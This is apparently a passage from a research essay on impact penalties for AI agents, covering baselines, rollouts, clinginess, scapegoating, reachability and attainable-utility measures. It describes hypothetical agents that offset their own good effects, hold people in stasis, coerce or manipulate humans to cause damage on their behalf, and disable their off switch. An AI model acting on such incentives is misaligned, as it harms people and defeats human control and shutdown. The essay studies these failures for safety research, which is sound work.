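To catch such effects, researchers use inaction rollouts, which are simulated futures in which the agent does nothing from some point on. The penalty compares a rollout from the state the agent has just reached with one from the state it would have reached by skipping its last action. When the agent puts the vase on the belt, the vase breaks only in the first rollout, so the penalty counts the breakage at that step.

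Turner and his coauthors compared the two futures at a single later time step, which is simple but misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step. For each source of value x, such as the reachability of one state, they compute a rollout value

RV_x(s) = (1 − γ) · [ V_x(s₀) + γ · V_x(s₁) + γ² · V_x(s₂) + … ]

where s₀ is s itself, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow if the agent does nothing. The deviation measure then compares these rollout values instead of the values of the two present states.

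If V is 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it breaks, a vase that will never break has a rollout value of 1. One that will break in two steps has a value of 1 − γ², so the agent is penalized for a loss of γ², or 0.98 with γ at 0.99. If the vase would take 100 steps to break, the loss is only 0.37, and at 300 steps it is 0.05. Rollouts therefore detect slow harms but give them less weight.

Rollouts also assume that the agent does nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout, it can take off but can't prepare for its landing. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead, so that the predicted future includes the landing. This change would matter for any plan whose first step is dangerous only if the agent abandons the plan.

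### The door and the red light

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues described a case where the stepwise baseline fails even with rollouts. An agent must open the front door of a house to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

When the agent opens the door, the rollout shows the vase breaking, so the agent is penalized at that moment. The penalty applies whether or not the agent later closes the door, because the rollout simulates the agent doing nothing after opening it. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so letting it break brings no further penalty.

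Suppose the trip is worth 50 points minus one for each step, takes three steps with the door left open and four if the agent closes it, and a broken vase costs β once. With a decrease-only measure, the totals are:

| | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts | 47 − β | 46 − β |
| Inaction baseline | 47 − β | 46 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent leaves the door open at any β, to save one step. An absolute measure makes this worse, because closing the door changes the default future again and adds another β to the penalty. Raising β doesn't help either, because above 47 the agent stays at home, even though it could have made the trip without harming anything. With the inaction baseline, the vase is safe in the world where the agent does nothing, so the agent closes the door as soon as β exceeds 1.

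Krakovna also gives a more serious example, in which an agent drives along a straight road and earns its reward on arrival. The car keeps moving at a constant speed if the agent does nothing after accelerating. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian is crossing. The stepwise penalty counts the predicted collision against the agent when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default, and braking would probably incur a further penalty. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with one in which the car never left and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the agent has a reason to stop.

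Closing the door and braking at the light are both offsetting, since the agent undoes the effects of its own earlier actions. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to do either, along with the incentive to put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues favored the stepwise baseline in 2019, but in their 2020 paper they recommended running the baseline from the start of the episode. They based this recommendation on reasoning about the door example and did not train agents on it.

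### Telling wanted offsetting from unwanted

Krakovna describes the problem as a tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. She distinguishes cases by whether the effect that the agent undoes is part of the task. An open door is only a means of getting to the store, so the agent should close it. The designer wanted the agent at the belt to keep the vase safe, so the agent should leave it safe. Neither inaction baseline separates these cases. The stepwise version discourages both kinds of offsetting, and the version that runs from the start permits both.

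The 2020 paper suggests leaving the distinction to the task reward. A designer can't list everything an agent should avoid, but should be able to say what the task is meant to achieve. So the agent would use the inaction baseline and earn its reward in every state where the task remains done, instead of once on completion.

In the belt example, suppose the agent earns w points for every step that the vase is off the belt, instead of a single reward of 50. Leaving the vase off earns 18w − 18β, and putting it back after one step earns w − 3β. The agent does best by leaving the vase off if β is below w, and by never touching it if β is above w. The remedy works here because no value of β makes the agent rescue the vase and then break it, although too strong a penalty still makes the agent useless.

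Lindner and colleagues raised three objections in 2021 to using rewards to prevent offsetting. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent pursue the rewarded states despite their side effects. Some tasks have no finished state and give rewards along the way instead. An agent that keeps receiving rewards after finishing its task has a reason to prevent people from shutting it down. They also doubted that a designer could reward every consequence that makes a task worth doing. For example, people want a vase taken off the belt so that it won't break, but they may also want to put flowers in it next week. If the designer leaves out the flowers, they get a reward of zero.

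Krakovna's other remedy is for tasks with occasional rewards, such as a single reward on completion. Whenever the agent receives a reward, the inaction baseline restarts from the current state. Once the agent has been rewarded for taking the vase off the belt, the baseline is a world in which the vase stays off, so the penalty no longer rewards putting it back. On the way to the store, the agent has not yet received a reward, so the baseline is still the house with the door closed, and leaving the door open is still penalized.

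This version still needs rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. Otherwise the agent could collect its reward while the vase was wobbling, and the restart would make the breakage part of the new default. Even with rollouts, the agent has to close the door before collecting the reward, because afterwards it has no reason to go back and close it. If an agent earned some reward at every step, the baseline would restart at every step and amount to the stepwise baseline.

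The problem becomes harder when a task has consequences all over the world. The entry *low impact* on the online reference site Arbital describes a hypothetical advanced AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual number of deaths where it would have been without the cure. Exempting everything that follows from completing the task would address this, but it would exempt too much. In the entry's example, an AI has to paint all cars pink. The exemption should allow people to notice that their cars are pink, but if the paint consists of self-replicating machines, it also covers the machines as they spread beyond the cars.

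The same objection applies to a proposal by Lindner and colleagues to use a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. Their baseline would stop the agent from interfering with anything the completed task causes, and let it offset everything else. But the pink paint causes both the surprised looks and the spreading machines, so the graph doesn't distinguish between them, even though the agent should leave the looks alone and stop the machines.

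*low impact* considers whether typicality could separate them. Most ways of painting a car make people notice, while very few start a plague of machines. But people would want an AI shutting down a nuclear plant to prevent a release of radioactivity, even if shutdowns typically caused one. The entry leaves open whether any test can work without a judgment about which consequences are good. If none can, it suggests that people could approve a short list of consequences in advance and use the impact measure to flag any other large ones.

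### Paying to escape the penalty

A rollout simulates the agent doing nothing after its current action, so the agent can lower its penalty by arranging for something else to act in its place. In the door example, it might fit a spring that closes the door automatically, which the household would be glad to have. The vase would then be safe in the rollout, and the agent would avoid the penalty for opening the door. If fitting the spring reduced the agent's reward by two points, it would be worthwhile whenever β exceeded 2.

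At the belt, the same reasoning could lead an agent with an absolute measure to build a device that returns any rescued vase to the belt. With the device in place, the vase would break whether or not the agent took it off, so taking it off would hardly change the predicted future, and the agent would earn its 50 points with almost no penalty. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo a rescue afterwards, but it can leave an incentive to arrange in advance for the rescue to be undone.

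In a related criticism, Stuart Armstrong argues that the stepwise baseline makes an agent inconsistent over time, by which he means that the agent would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later. In his example, a robot gets a reward for reaching a blue button, while its attainable-utility penalty tracks how well it could reach a red one. As the robot walks, its distance from the red button changes, and the penalty applies to each change.

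Suppose that reaching the red button is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and the robot starts seven steps from the button, passes within one step of it, and ends seven steps away again. Its ability to reach the button rises from 0.9⁷, about 0.48, to 0.9, then falls back. With an absolute measure, the walk incurs a total penalty of about 0.84β. If the robot could first disable its own ability to reach the button for a very long time, it would incur a penalty of at most 0.48β for the loss and almost none for the walk. It could therefore lower its total penalty by disabling an ability it never intended to use.

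Armstrong later traced the inconsistency to the deviation measure. Attainable utility depends on the best the agent could do with its available actions, so the agent can change its penalty by changing which actions are available. This can happen with the other baselines too, so returning to the inaction baseline would not solve it. A penalty that depended only on the state of the world, not on the agent's abilities, would avoid this form of the problem. But an agent could still put itself in a state where some actions did nothing, which would have the same effect.

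### What it means to do nothing

The designer of a gridworld can supply a noop action as the default. Choosing a default outside a gridworld is difficult, and the 2020 paper assumes this problem is already solved. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, argues that researchers should say explicitly when a solution depends on an unsolved part of the problem.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, define the default as a world where the AI was never successfully turned on. They imagine that its start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The baseline is the range of futures that would be likely if the gas blocked it. The designers can make the chance of blocking as small as they like, so they will almost certainly get to use their AI.

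This definition needs no special action, but it depends on what people would do next. In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein concede that if the AI failed to start, its designers would probably try again. The baseline would then contain the same AI doing the same things slightly later, so almost anything the AI did would look like a small change. They mention possible ways to make the AI ignore such attempts but leave the details for elsewhere.

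Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's presence alone can affect its environment, so running an agent that takes no action may not be equivalent to not deploying it. Armstrong and Levinstein would reduce the difference by sealing the AI off so that people cannot tell whether it is active. Its decisions would then be the only visible source of impact.

A car on a winding road is a hard case for all these definitions. Krakovna and colleagues used it in 2019 as an objection to the stepwise baseline with a noop action. A car that nobody steers will crash at the next bend, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee. An absolute measure even penalizes the agent for steering, because staying on the road is a large departure from crashing.

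Running the baseline from the start helps if the car was parked in a garage then. If the agent does nothing, the coffee is safe, but the car never leaves the garage, so the whole journey counts as a deviation. If the agent took over from a human driver at speed, as in a case that Lindner and colleagues discuss, doing nothing from the start also leads to a crash. If nobody had ever turned the agent on, the human might have kept driving or taken the train.

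Krakovna and colleagues suggested following the road as a better default, but admitted that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues thought experts could write a safe default policy in some cases, but that doing so would take time and not always be feasible. They called the general problem unsolved for any task that needs continuous control.

Another possible default is what people expected the agent to do. This matches ordinary judgments about traffic better than either form of inaction does. If the default were that every other driver fell unconscious, normal driving would count as an enormous intervention. If the default were that they had all stayed at home, each would have a large impact just by taking up space on the road. People expect other drivers to drive normally, so measured against that expectation, normal driving has almost no impact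 and a sudden crash has a large one.

A passenger expects the car to follow the road and the coffee to stay in its cup, so this default handles the spill correctly. But the agent would need to know a great deal about what people expect, and impact penalties were appealing partly because nobody would have to spell such things out. People can also be unsure what they themselves expect. A passenger may be startled when the driver brakes hard at a yellow light, then think a moment later that this driver always does that.

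## Who answers for what people do in response to the agent

The diner in the sushi restaurant eats no matter what the agent does, so an inaction baseline can treat the meal as something that would have happened anyway. But outside gridworlds, people respond to what a machine does. If a robot moves a vase into the hallway and the owner trips over it and breaks it, the inaction baseline counts the breakage against the robot, because the vase would have survived if the robot had done nothing. An agent that expects this has a reason to manage how people respond to it.

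### Clinginess

Alexander Turner, who helped develop the stepwise baseline, described this problem in *Worrying about the Vase*, a 2018 post on his blog, turntrout. The post proposes whitelisting, in which a designer shows the agent examples of acceptable changes, and the agent loses points for every other kind of change to the objects around it. Turner tested this in 100 randomly generated gridworlds of at most five cells by five. An ordinary Q-learning agent broke more than 80 vases, while the whitelisting agent broke none as long as it could recognize objects fairly reliably.

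The agent was alone in those grids. A whitelist specifies which changes are acceptable but not who may make them, so if other people are around, the agent loses points for their breakages too. Turner called an agent clingy when it "not only stops itself from having certain effects, but also stops you". The agent that takes the diner's sushi is clingy. He wrote that if the penalty is large compared with the task reward, the easiest course may be to put the relevant objects in some kind of protected stasis before doing the task. He thought this might not be a problem if the agent's goal was already nearly right and the penalty was well scaled.

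In the comments, AI researcher Abram Demski called clinginess the method's most damning flaw. He wanted a safeguard that would do no harm when added to an AI that already had the right goals. Whitelisting fails that test because it would make such an AI try to reduce the impact of everything in the universe. Krakovna agreed that the flaw was serious and suggested an inaction baseline.

Turner replied that people also act differently because of the agent, and that this baseline would still penalize the difference. He gave the example of people who will die of cancer if the agent does nothing. The whitelist may allow the agent to cure them, but the survivors would go on to break things, so he wrote that the agent would probably cure them and then put them in stasis.

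### Ways to start a forest fire

A second post on turntrout, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, is about where an agent's responsibility ends. Turner's example is a small forest fire in California. Someone could light it in plain view, or deliberately persuade another person to light it. They could incite that person unintentionally, though perhaps they should have foreseen it. They could set off a fairly complicated chain of events that ends with another person deciding to light the fire. Or they could do something trivial that leads to a fire the way a butterfly's wingbeat might lead to a storm.

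If a person's action leads to a fire, at what point can they truly say that they didn't start it? Turner wrote that, taken literally, the cases may not differ much, because in each one the fire happens if the person acts and not otherwise. He suspected that people feel less responsible for the later cases because they can't predict them. Someone who knew every result of every action, and still chose one that led to the fire, would have nobody else to blame. A very capable agent with a do-nothing baseline would be close to that position and would have a reason to take precautions everywhere its influence reached.

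Across the series, however, the fire becomes harder to foresee, and in the middle cases somebody else also decides to light it. Perfect prediction removes only the first difference. A teacher who somehow knew that a pupil would write a cruel book twenty years later would still not have written it. A longer list in *Worrying about the Vase* comes closer to separating foresight from other people's decisions, because it distinguishes an arsonist who was already inclined to start a fire from one who was not. In a footnote there, Turner called responsibility an important part of moral theory that deserved rescue. He then looked for a calculation that would attribute to the machine its own effects but not people's choices.

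### The machine moves the vase, and a person breaks it

Turner sets up a game between a machine, M, and a human, H, who can stand for everyone else. He makes the strong assumptions that the designers can identify every agent in the environment and that M can perfectly predict what each would do in any circumstances, including ones that never arise. He then works through three settings.

In the simplest case, M chooses once between two buttons. One razes a city for a gain of 0.001 units of utility, and the other does nothing. Comparing each button with doing nothing gives the right answer here, because nobody has time to respond.

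Next, both players make a series of choices, but earlier choices don't affect which options are available later or what those options do. H watches M and may respond. Suppose M switches on a light, and H sees it and presses a button that floods a cellar. If M had done nothing, H would have seen no light and the cellar would have stayed dry, so the simple comparison counts the flood against M. Turner corrects this by letting H act in the comparison world as if M had carried out its plan, even though M does nothing there. The cellar then floods in both worlds, so the penalty no longer includes the flood.

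That correction fails when choices build on each other. Suppose M pushes a vase within H's reach, and H decides to break it. In the corrected comparison, H still tries to break the vase but can't reach it, so it survives. The vase breaks only in the actual world, so M is again penalized for H's decision.

Turner's solution, the iterative counterfactual, tests M's actions one at a time. For each action, it compares two simulations, one in which M follows its plan through that action and then stops, and one in which M stops just before it. This exempts H's decision only if the simulated H responds to all of M's earlier actions but not to the one being tested.

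| Action under test | Simulation with the action | Simulation without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| M pushes the vase | vase near H, who has not yet responded | vase in its old place | vase moved |
| M does nothing further | H breaks the vase | H breaks the vase | none |

M may lose points for moving the vase, but not for H's decision to break it.

Turner adds a condition for plans that look harmful only when something cuts them short. If M pushes a vase off a table and catches it, the simulation that stops after the push ends with a broken vase. An effect therefore counts only if it also happens, at the same time, when M completes its whole plan. This rule also gives the right result for the agent that opens the front door on its way to the store. If the agent closes the door behind it, the vase never breaks, so there is nothing to count. If the agent leaves the door open and the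 wind knocks the vase over, the breakage counts against opening the door.

The number of simulations grows with the number of M's actions, not with the number of people H represents. The method also makes it hard for M to use a coming disaster to avoid a penalty for its own damage. If an asteroid is about to strike, M avoids the penalty only if it does the same thing to the same objects at the same moment as the asteroid would. All of this assumes that M can predict everything. Even the vase calculation requires predicting a person's response to something that never happened, which is harder than stopping a simulated belt.

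### Holding people still or working through them

Because the iterative counterfactual exempts H's choices, M can avoid the penalty by getting H to do what M would lose points for doing itself. This is called scapegoating in a list of requirements for impact measures that Turner also posted on turntrout. As Turner described it, M could threaten H with something terrible or, if it had more direct access to H, coerce H in some other way. He wrote that exempting people's choices amounts to assuming that people are incorruptible.

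If a penalty counts people's reactions, the agent has a reason to keep people from reacting, and if it exempts them, the agent has a reason to get its effects through those reactions. Turner presented counting and exempting reactions as the ends of a continuum. A simple model shows why a compromise may not help.

Let λ be the share of people's reactions that counts against the agent, from 0 to 1. Causing a certain kind of damage costs the agent β if it does so directly. Preventing a person from causing that damage in response to the agent costs c in task reward, and getting a person to cause it on the agent's behalf costs p. The agent gains by restraining people when c < λβ, and by working through them when p < (1 − λ)β. With β at 10, c at 2 and p at 3:

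| λ | Penalty if a person reacts | Penalty avoided by using a person | What the agent has reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | work through people |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | both |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | restrain people |

To remove both incentives, c must be at least λβ and p at least (1 − λ)β, so c + p must be at least β. In the example c + p is 5, which is less than β, so no value of λ works. Cutting β to 5 would allow a λ of 0.4, but would also reduce the agent's penalty for doing the damage itself. A more capable agent could presumably both restrain and persuade people with less effort, which would leave the designer less room in choosing λ and β.

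Turner suspected that any better solution would either somehow restrict what the simulated agents know at each step or use some equivalent of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among people who produced a result together. The rule averages what each person adds on joining, over every order in which they could have joined. The vase breaks only if M pushes it and H hits it, so whoever joins second completes the breakage. Each is second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the blame.

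The middle row of the table shows this case. The split would be the same if M had forced H at gunpoint to break the vase, because the breakage still requires both of them. If M arranged for the damage to require nine people as well as itself, its share would fall to a tenth. The ordinary Shapley value measures how necessary each participant was and does not account for whether anyone acted freely, though a more elaborate version might do better.

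### Stasis as a side effect

Krakovna called the tradeoff interesting but doubted that a penalty counting people's reactions would necessarily lead an agent to put people in stasis. She pointed out that stasis is itself a large effect, so the penalty might instead encourage the agent to avoid undue influence on people.

In the model above, her objection raises c, because restraining someone now incurs its own penalty. If restraining a person always counted as at least as large a change as whatever that person would have done, the agent would never gain by restraining them. The designer could then set λ to 1, which would also remove the incentive to work through people.

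This answer works well for people who would be active anyway. If the agent does nothing, the neighbors go to work, so freezing them is a large departure from what would have happened. The answer is much weaker for Turner's cancer patients, who die if the agent does nothing. A cured patient who lies motionless is closer to that outcome than one who goes home. Suppose a cure earns 50 points and the patient would go on to make 30 changes, each with a one-point penalty. The agent keeps 20 points if it lets the patient leave, but may keep nearly 50 if it confines the patient to bed. Turner said he didn't know how to count stopping people as an effect without also creating a strong incentive for offsetting.

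He considered a different penalty, on any departure from the exact sequence of changes that would have happened without the agent. He thought it might avoid both manipulation and stasis, but only by locking the world into one particular history. Krakovna replied with the asteroid example. If the agent deflects the asteroid, people carry on with their lives, while the baseline has no human activity at all. Everything they do is a departure from the baseline, so the agent has an incentive to offset the rescue.

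Krakovna's reply to Turner therefore doesn't help the people who benefit most from the agent. In 2021, Daniel Filan asked her on AXRP about a closely related case, an AI that cures cancer. People would live longer and do things with the extra years, which she called a desirable effect. But a penalty might need information about human preferences to treat it as desirable. She had no solution and described the whole question as open.

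### Restraint before and after the act

Turner raised a more general worry about measures that penalize gains as well as losses. Whenever people do something new in response to the agent, they make new states reachable. An agent that is penalized for those gains has a reason to stop anyone from doing anything new, which Turner thought might be the most intense form of clinginess possible.

Krakovna answered that the stepwise inaction baseline, which restarts after every action, deals with part of this. Once the agent has acted, the baseline includes people's responses, so the agent gains nothing by suppressing them. But while the agent is still choosing an action, the rollout includes those responses, so the agent will prefer actions that lead people to change less. She suggested calling the suppression afterwards "ex post" clinginess and the preference beforehand "ex ante" clinginess.

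She thought this advance preference was desirable on the whole, because the same foresight discourages an agent from causing damage through a long chain of other people's reactions. A company that expects buyers to misuse a product might reasonably sell a safer one. Turner agreed that such foresight is good when a reasonable person uses it, but he feared that an agent would look for plans that constrain people's responses in advance as tightly as possible.

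Suppose releasing a cure would lead people to make ten changes, each of which adds β to the agent's penalty. The agent first persuades a government to adopt a rule that confines this one cure to a single hospital. In the rollout after that step, the agent does nothing more, so the cure never appears and the rule restricts nothing. The agent then releases the cure, and people make only one change. The total penalty falls from 10β to roughly β, while most patients go untreated.

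Krakovna's point about stasis doesn't exclude this, because the rule doesn't hold anyone still in the forecast used to calculate its penalty. A measure of what people or agents could do, rather than what they are expected to do, might register the rule as the loss of an option. Turner thought that reliably eliminating such plans would take another safeguard besides the penalty.

The stepwise baseline solves part of the problem, but it also creates another. Krakovna turned against it in 2020 because it discourages an agent from closing the door it has opened. If a designer goes back to a baseline that runs from the start, people's responses count against the agent at every later step, so the agent again has a reason to suppress them.

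In a later 2018 post on turntrout, Turner predicted that an agent using relative reachability with such a baseline would be "incredibly clingy" and, as time passed, would keep trying to preserve the opportunities of an increasingly outdated course of events. The Sushi experiments don't test this prediction, because the diner ignores the agent.

### People who become too capable

Another exchange concerned penalties on ability. For each goal i in its set, Turner's attainable-utility penalty compares the agent's prospects after taking action a in state s with its prospects after doing nothing, written ∅:

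penalty(s, a) = Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

A commenter saw a loophole in which the agent builds a machine slightly worse than itself at achieving goal i and sets it loose to pursue that goal. The commenter wondered about removing the comparison with doing nothing, so that the penalty depended on Q_i(s, a) alone. The agent would then have a reason to stop any person from becoming too good at achieving goal i, which the commenter thought would be bad. On this view, the underlying problem is that the penalty doesn't distinguish people from machines the agent has built.

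Turner disagreed about what the change would do. He replied that if the agent can observe the whole state of the world, the altered penalty would stop people from pursuing goal i, not from becoming good at it. He thought the change was a pretty decent idea if the agent can observe only part of the world.

He didn't explain his reasoning, but an example shows what he may have meant. Suppose goal i is a garden full of roses. If a gardener plants them, the agent could achieve the goal just by standing there, so Q_i rises. Q_i doesn't rise because of a gardener who could plant roses but doesn't. If the agent can't see the garden and its goals concern only what it sees, the roses don't change Q_i.

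This narrows the commenter's claim, but the agent still has a reason to stop the gardener from planting. The distinction between ability and use also disappears when ability predicts use. If the agent expects the gardener to plant roses as soon as she learns how, Q_i rises when she learns, and the easiest time to intervene may be before her first lesson.

The commenter also asked who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. The answer depends on Carl's age and much else, and the commenter doubted that any simple penalty could capture it. Turner called responsibility a red herring in impact measurement. In his 2018 post predicting that relative reachability would cause clinginess, he had blamed the dilemma on thinking about "effects on the world" and proposed defining impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. By 2019, on turntrout, he argued that theories of impact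 based on the state of the world no longer deserved attention.

His definition changes what the penalty measures, but a designer still has to decide whether to count changes in ability that happen through other people's choices. With the rollouts that Turner and his coauthors used, the penalty counts all such changes, whoever makes the choice. It doesn't explicitly divide blame, and he pointed out that scapegoating arises only in approaches that do. This puts the agent at the end of the continuum where people's reactions count in full. The stepwise baseline limits restraint after the act, but nothing in the penalty itself rules out restraint beforehand.

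Anyone who wants to exempt some reactions and count others has to distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation. In one post, Turner asked how to separate a machine that forces a person to break a vase at gunpoint from one that does something, after which the person decides to break it. He wanted a method that involved no value judgments, but ended the post somewhat less hopeful of finding one. His reason for wanting it appears in his list of requirements on turntrout, which he later disowned as a way of grading impact measures. An impact penalty is most useful when an attempt to teach an AI human values has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the AI having learned them.

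Krakovna said on AXRP that a useful penalty that doesn't depend on human values was probably impossible, and that having one might not be so important. She seems to be right, at least about manipulation. A warning and a threat can use the same words and lead to the same act, so a penalty that treats them differently has to depend on some information about what the listener wants. An agent that has learned this information badly could mistake its own threats for warnings and avoid the penalty.

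## What a penalty counts as a loss

Even when it is clear who caused a change, a penalty needs a deviation measure to determine how large the change is. Two measures with the same baseline can count the same event differently, as a loss, a gain or no change, so they can give the agent reasons to prevent different things.

### Three formulas

Krakovna and colleagues start from reachability, which says how surely and how quickly the agent could get from one state to another if it tried. For two states x and y,

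R(x; y) = max over π of E[ γ_r^N ]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ_r is exactly 1, delay doesn't matter, and R is the probability that the agent ever gets to y under the best policy for doing so.

Unreachability depends only on the way back to the baseline state b:

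d_UR(s; b) = 1 − R(s; b)

Relative reachability compares the actual state s with the baseline for every state x in the set S of all states, and averages the losses:

d_RR(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

Attainable utility replaces the states with a set G of other goals. V_g(s) is the most reward the agent could collect for goal g, starting from s:

d_AU(s; b) = (1/|G|) · Σ | V_g(b) − V_g(s) |

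If each goal is to reach one particular state once, attainable utility amounts to relative reachability, except that the formula above counts gains as well as losses.

Under relative reachability, a gain in one place doesn't cancel a loss in another. Krakovna and colleagues contrast it with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over what happens next. If the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, its empowerment might stay the same, so a penalty on lost empowerment could fail to include the loss of the sushi. Relative reachability would still count every lost sushi state in full.

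### The box in the corner

The Box environment shows why unreachability is too crude a measure. On the quicker route to the goal, the agent pushes a box into a corner and can't get it out. On the careful route, it pushes the box to the right, where it can still move it. Even then, the agent can't restore the starting state exactly, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the wrong side of it. Unreachability is therefore at its maximum of 1 on both routes.

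In the vase room, as before, the quick route takes five steps and the careful one takes seven. The agent first moves the box on its second step. Suppose pushing the box into the corner makes 70% of states unreachable, and pushing it right makes only 10% unreachable (the percentages are invented).

| | Into the corner | To the right |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 45 | 43 |
| Unreachability | 45 − 4β | 43 − 6β |
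| Relative reachability | 45 − 2.8β | 43 − 0.6β |

With the unreachability penalty, raising β only makes the corner more attractive, because the agent receives the maximum penalty at each extra step of the careful route. With relative reachability, the agent takes the careful route once β exceeds about 0.9.

The experiments gave the same result. Unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines, no better than an agent with no penalty, while relative reachability and attainable utility came close to the best possible score with all three. But a measure that counts more losses also gives the agent more to protect. In the sushi restaurant, only the two better measures made the agent take the diner's food.

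### From the starting state, nothing counts as a gain

With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability also counts other people's progress as a loss. The argument for this uses Krakovna and colleagues' definition but is not theirs. It assumes that the world, including the people in it, is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same result. It also assumes that γ_r is 1, the penalty uses the true reachabilities, and the baseline stays fixed at the starting state s₀.

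Suppose the agent has taken a series of actions from s₀ to s_t and can get from there to some state x. An agent in s₀ could take the same actions to reach s_t and then continue to x, so x was already reachable from s₀. Under these assumptions R is always 0 or 1, so R(s_t; x) is never larger than R(s₀; x).

A change can therefore never count as a gain. The penalty is the share of states that have closed since the start. The same argument applies between any two later moments, so a closed state never reopens and the penalty never falls. Because there are no increases, penalizing only decreases gives the same result as penalizing all differences.

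The people of a hypothetical riverside village plan to build a bridge and then a market on the far bank, and nobody will ever be able to remove either.

| State of the village | States still reachable | Penalty per step |
|---|---|---|
| No bridge | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Bridge | 2 of 3 | β/3 |
| Bridge and market | 1 of 3 | 2β/3 |

The bridge and the market add nothing to the agent's score, since both were possible from the start. The loss of the empty riverbank counts equally whether the agent or the villagers started building, because the formula has no term for who acted. An agent that can hold up the work keeps its penalty at zero. All three states stay open to it because it could always let the villagers build the next day, and the same reasoning applies every day.

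An agent that can't stop the builders has no decision to make, and if the agent could have the bridge taken down again, building it wouldn't make any state unreachable. The penalty also depends on how detailed the description of the world is. If each state includes the date or what people remember, every step makes all earlier states unreachable, so the penalty rises whatever anyone does and the agent can only influence how fast.

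Some gains become possible when we relax the assumptions. With γ_r below 1, a distant state becomes more reachable as the agent moves closer to it. If the agent is k steps from the start, reachability can rise by at most 1 − γ_r^k, which is less than 0.1 after ten steps with γ_r at 0.99. After thousands of steps that limit is close to 1, so a distant achievement could register as a large gain. The agent still earns nothing for it, because a decrease-only measure ignores the gain and an absolute one penalizes it.

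Reachability can also rise by chance. If the bridge has an even chance of standing, its reachability is 0.5 at the start and 1 once it stands. But R is already the probability of success under the best policy, so its average over all outcomes can't rise, whatever the agent does.

Discoveries also did not count as gains in the experiments, where the agents learned reachability from the transitions they had seen. When an agent found a way to a new state, the program marked that state as reachable from every earlier state known to lead there, including the start.

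The argument fails for the inaction baseline, because the agent's actual state may not be reachable from the state it would be in if it had done nothing. If the agent prevents a flood from destroying the bridge, it can reach states that it could not have reached otherwise. These are real gains, so the designer has to decide whether to penalize them.

### The off switch

Krakovna and colleagues write the better measures in one general form:

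d(s; b) = Σ w_x · f( V_x(b) − V_x(s) )

Here x ranges over states or goals, V_x is the state's reachability or the goal's attainable reward, and w_x is a weight. The function f determines whether the measure is decrease-only or absolute. In their standard forms, relative reachability is decrease-only and attainable utility is absolute.

The 2019 version of their paper tested how this choice affects an agent with an off switch, using an environment from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli. The switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal, unless the agent disables it first.

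| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | leaves the switch alone | leaves the switch alone |
| Relative reachability, decrease-only | leaves the switch alone | disables it |
| Relative reachability, absolute | leaves the switch alone | leaves the switch alone |
| Attainable utility, decrease-only | leaves the switch alone | disables it |
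| Attainable utility, absolute | leaves the switch alone | leaves the switch alone |

A small example from Turner in 2018 suggests why. An agent lives in a row of three squares and has three other goals, one for being in each square. It achieves none of them when it is off. If it expects somebody to switch it off, each goal is worth 0 if it does nothing and 1 if it disables the switch. The average difference is 1, the largest possible, but the average decrease is 0, so a decrease-only measure doesn't penalize the agent for disabling the switch. Turner had predicted that relative reachability would fail this test.

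The starting-state baseline did well with every measure. Krakovna and colleagues think this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible, so the agent can no longer reach any state in which the switch works. The property that makes the agent take the diner's sushi also makes it leave its own off switch intact.

This result comes from one environment and depends on how the experimenter represents a shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues report that it did not hold in another gridworld, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. A stuck agent keeps losing points for everything it can no longer reach, which probably gives it a reason to avoid being stuck. They also had no results of their own for the stepwise baseline in this second gridworld, because their rollouts assumed a deterministic environment and this one was not deterministic.

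Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing all differences discourages desirable changes more than a decrease-only penalty does. Suppose the agent would earn 10 points for reinforcing the bridge before the flood, and the bridge would keep half of all states reachable for the remaining 20 steps. A decrease-only measure adds no penalty. An absolute one adds 0.5β at every step, or 10β in total, which outweighs the reward if β is above 1, so the agent doesn't reinforce the bridge. The formula treats an agent escaping shutdown and a village escaping a flood alike, because both keep open options that would otherwise have closed.

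A designer who wants the agent to respect the switch and also save the bridge would have to specify in the measure which gains are welcome.

### Whose judgment of what matters

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues note that people care about some states much more than others, and suggest weights that the agent could learn from human feedback. Krakovna, Turner and Koen Holtman, who had also worked on measures of lost options, argued online about how much human judgment a measure needs.

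Krakovna had argued that measures based on options can separate serious effects from trivial ones, because hitting a pedestrian eliminates more options than making a pigeon fly away. Holtman asked about a mobile AI that has to choose between driving over one person, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have very particular ideas about how those lives compare, and he doubted that a designer could reproduce those ideas by tuning the constants in a formula for lost options.

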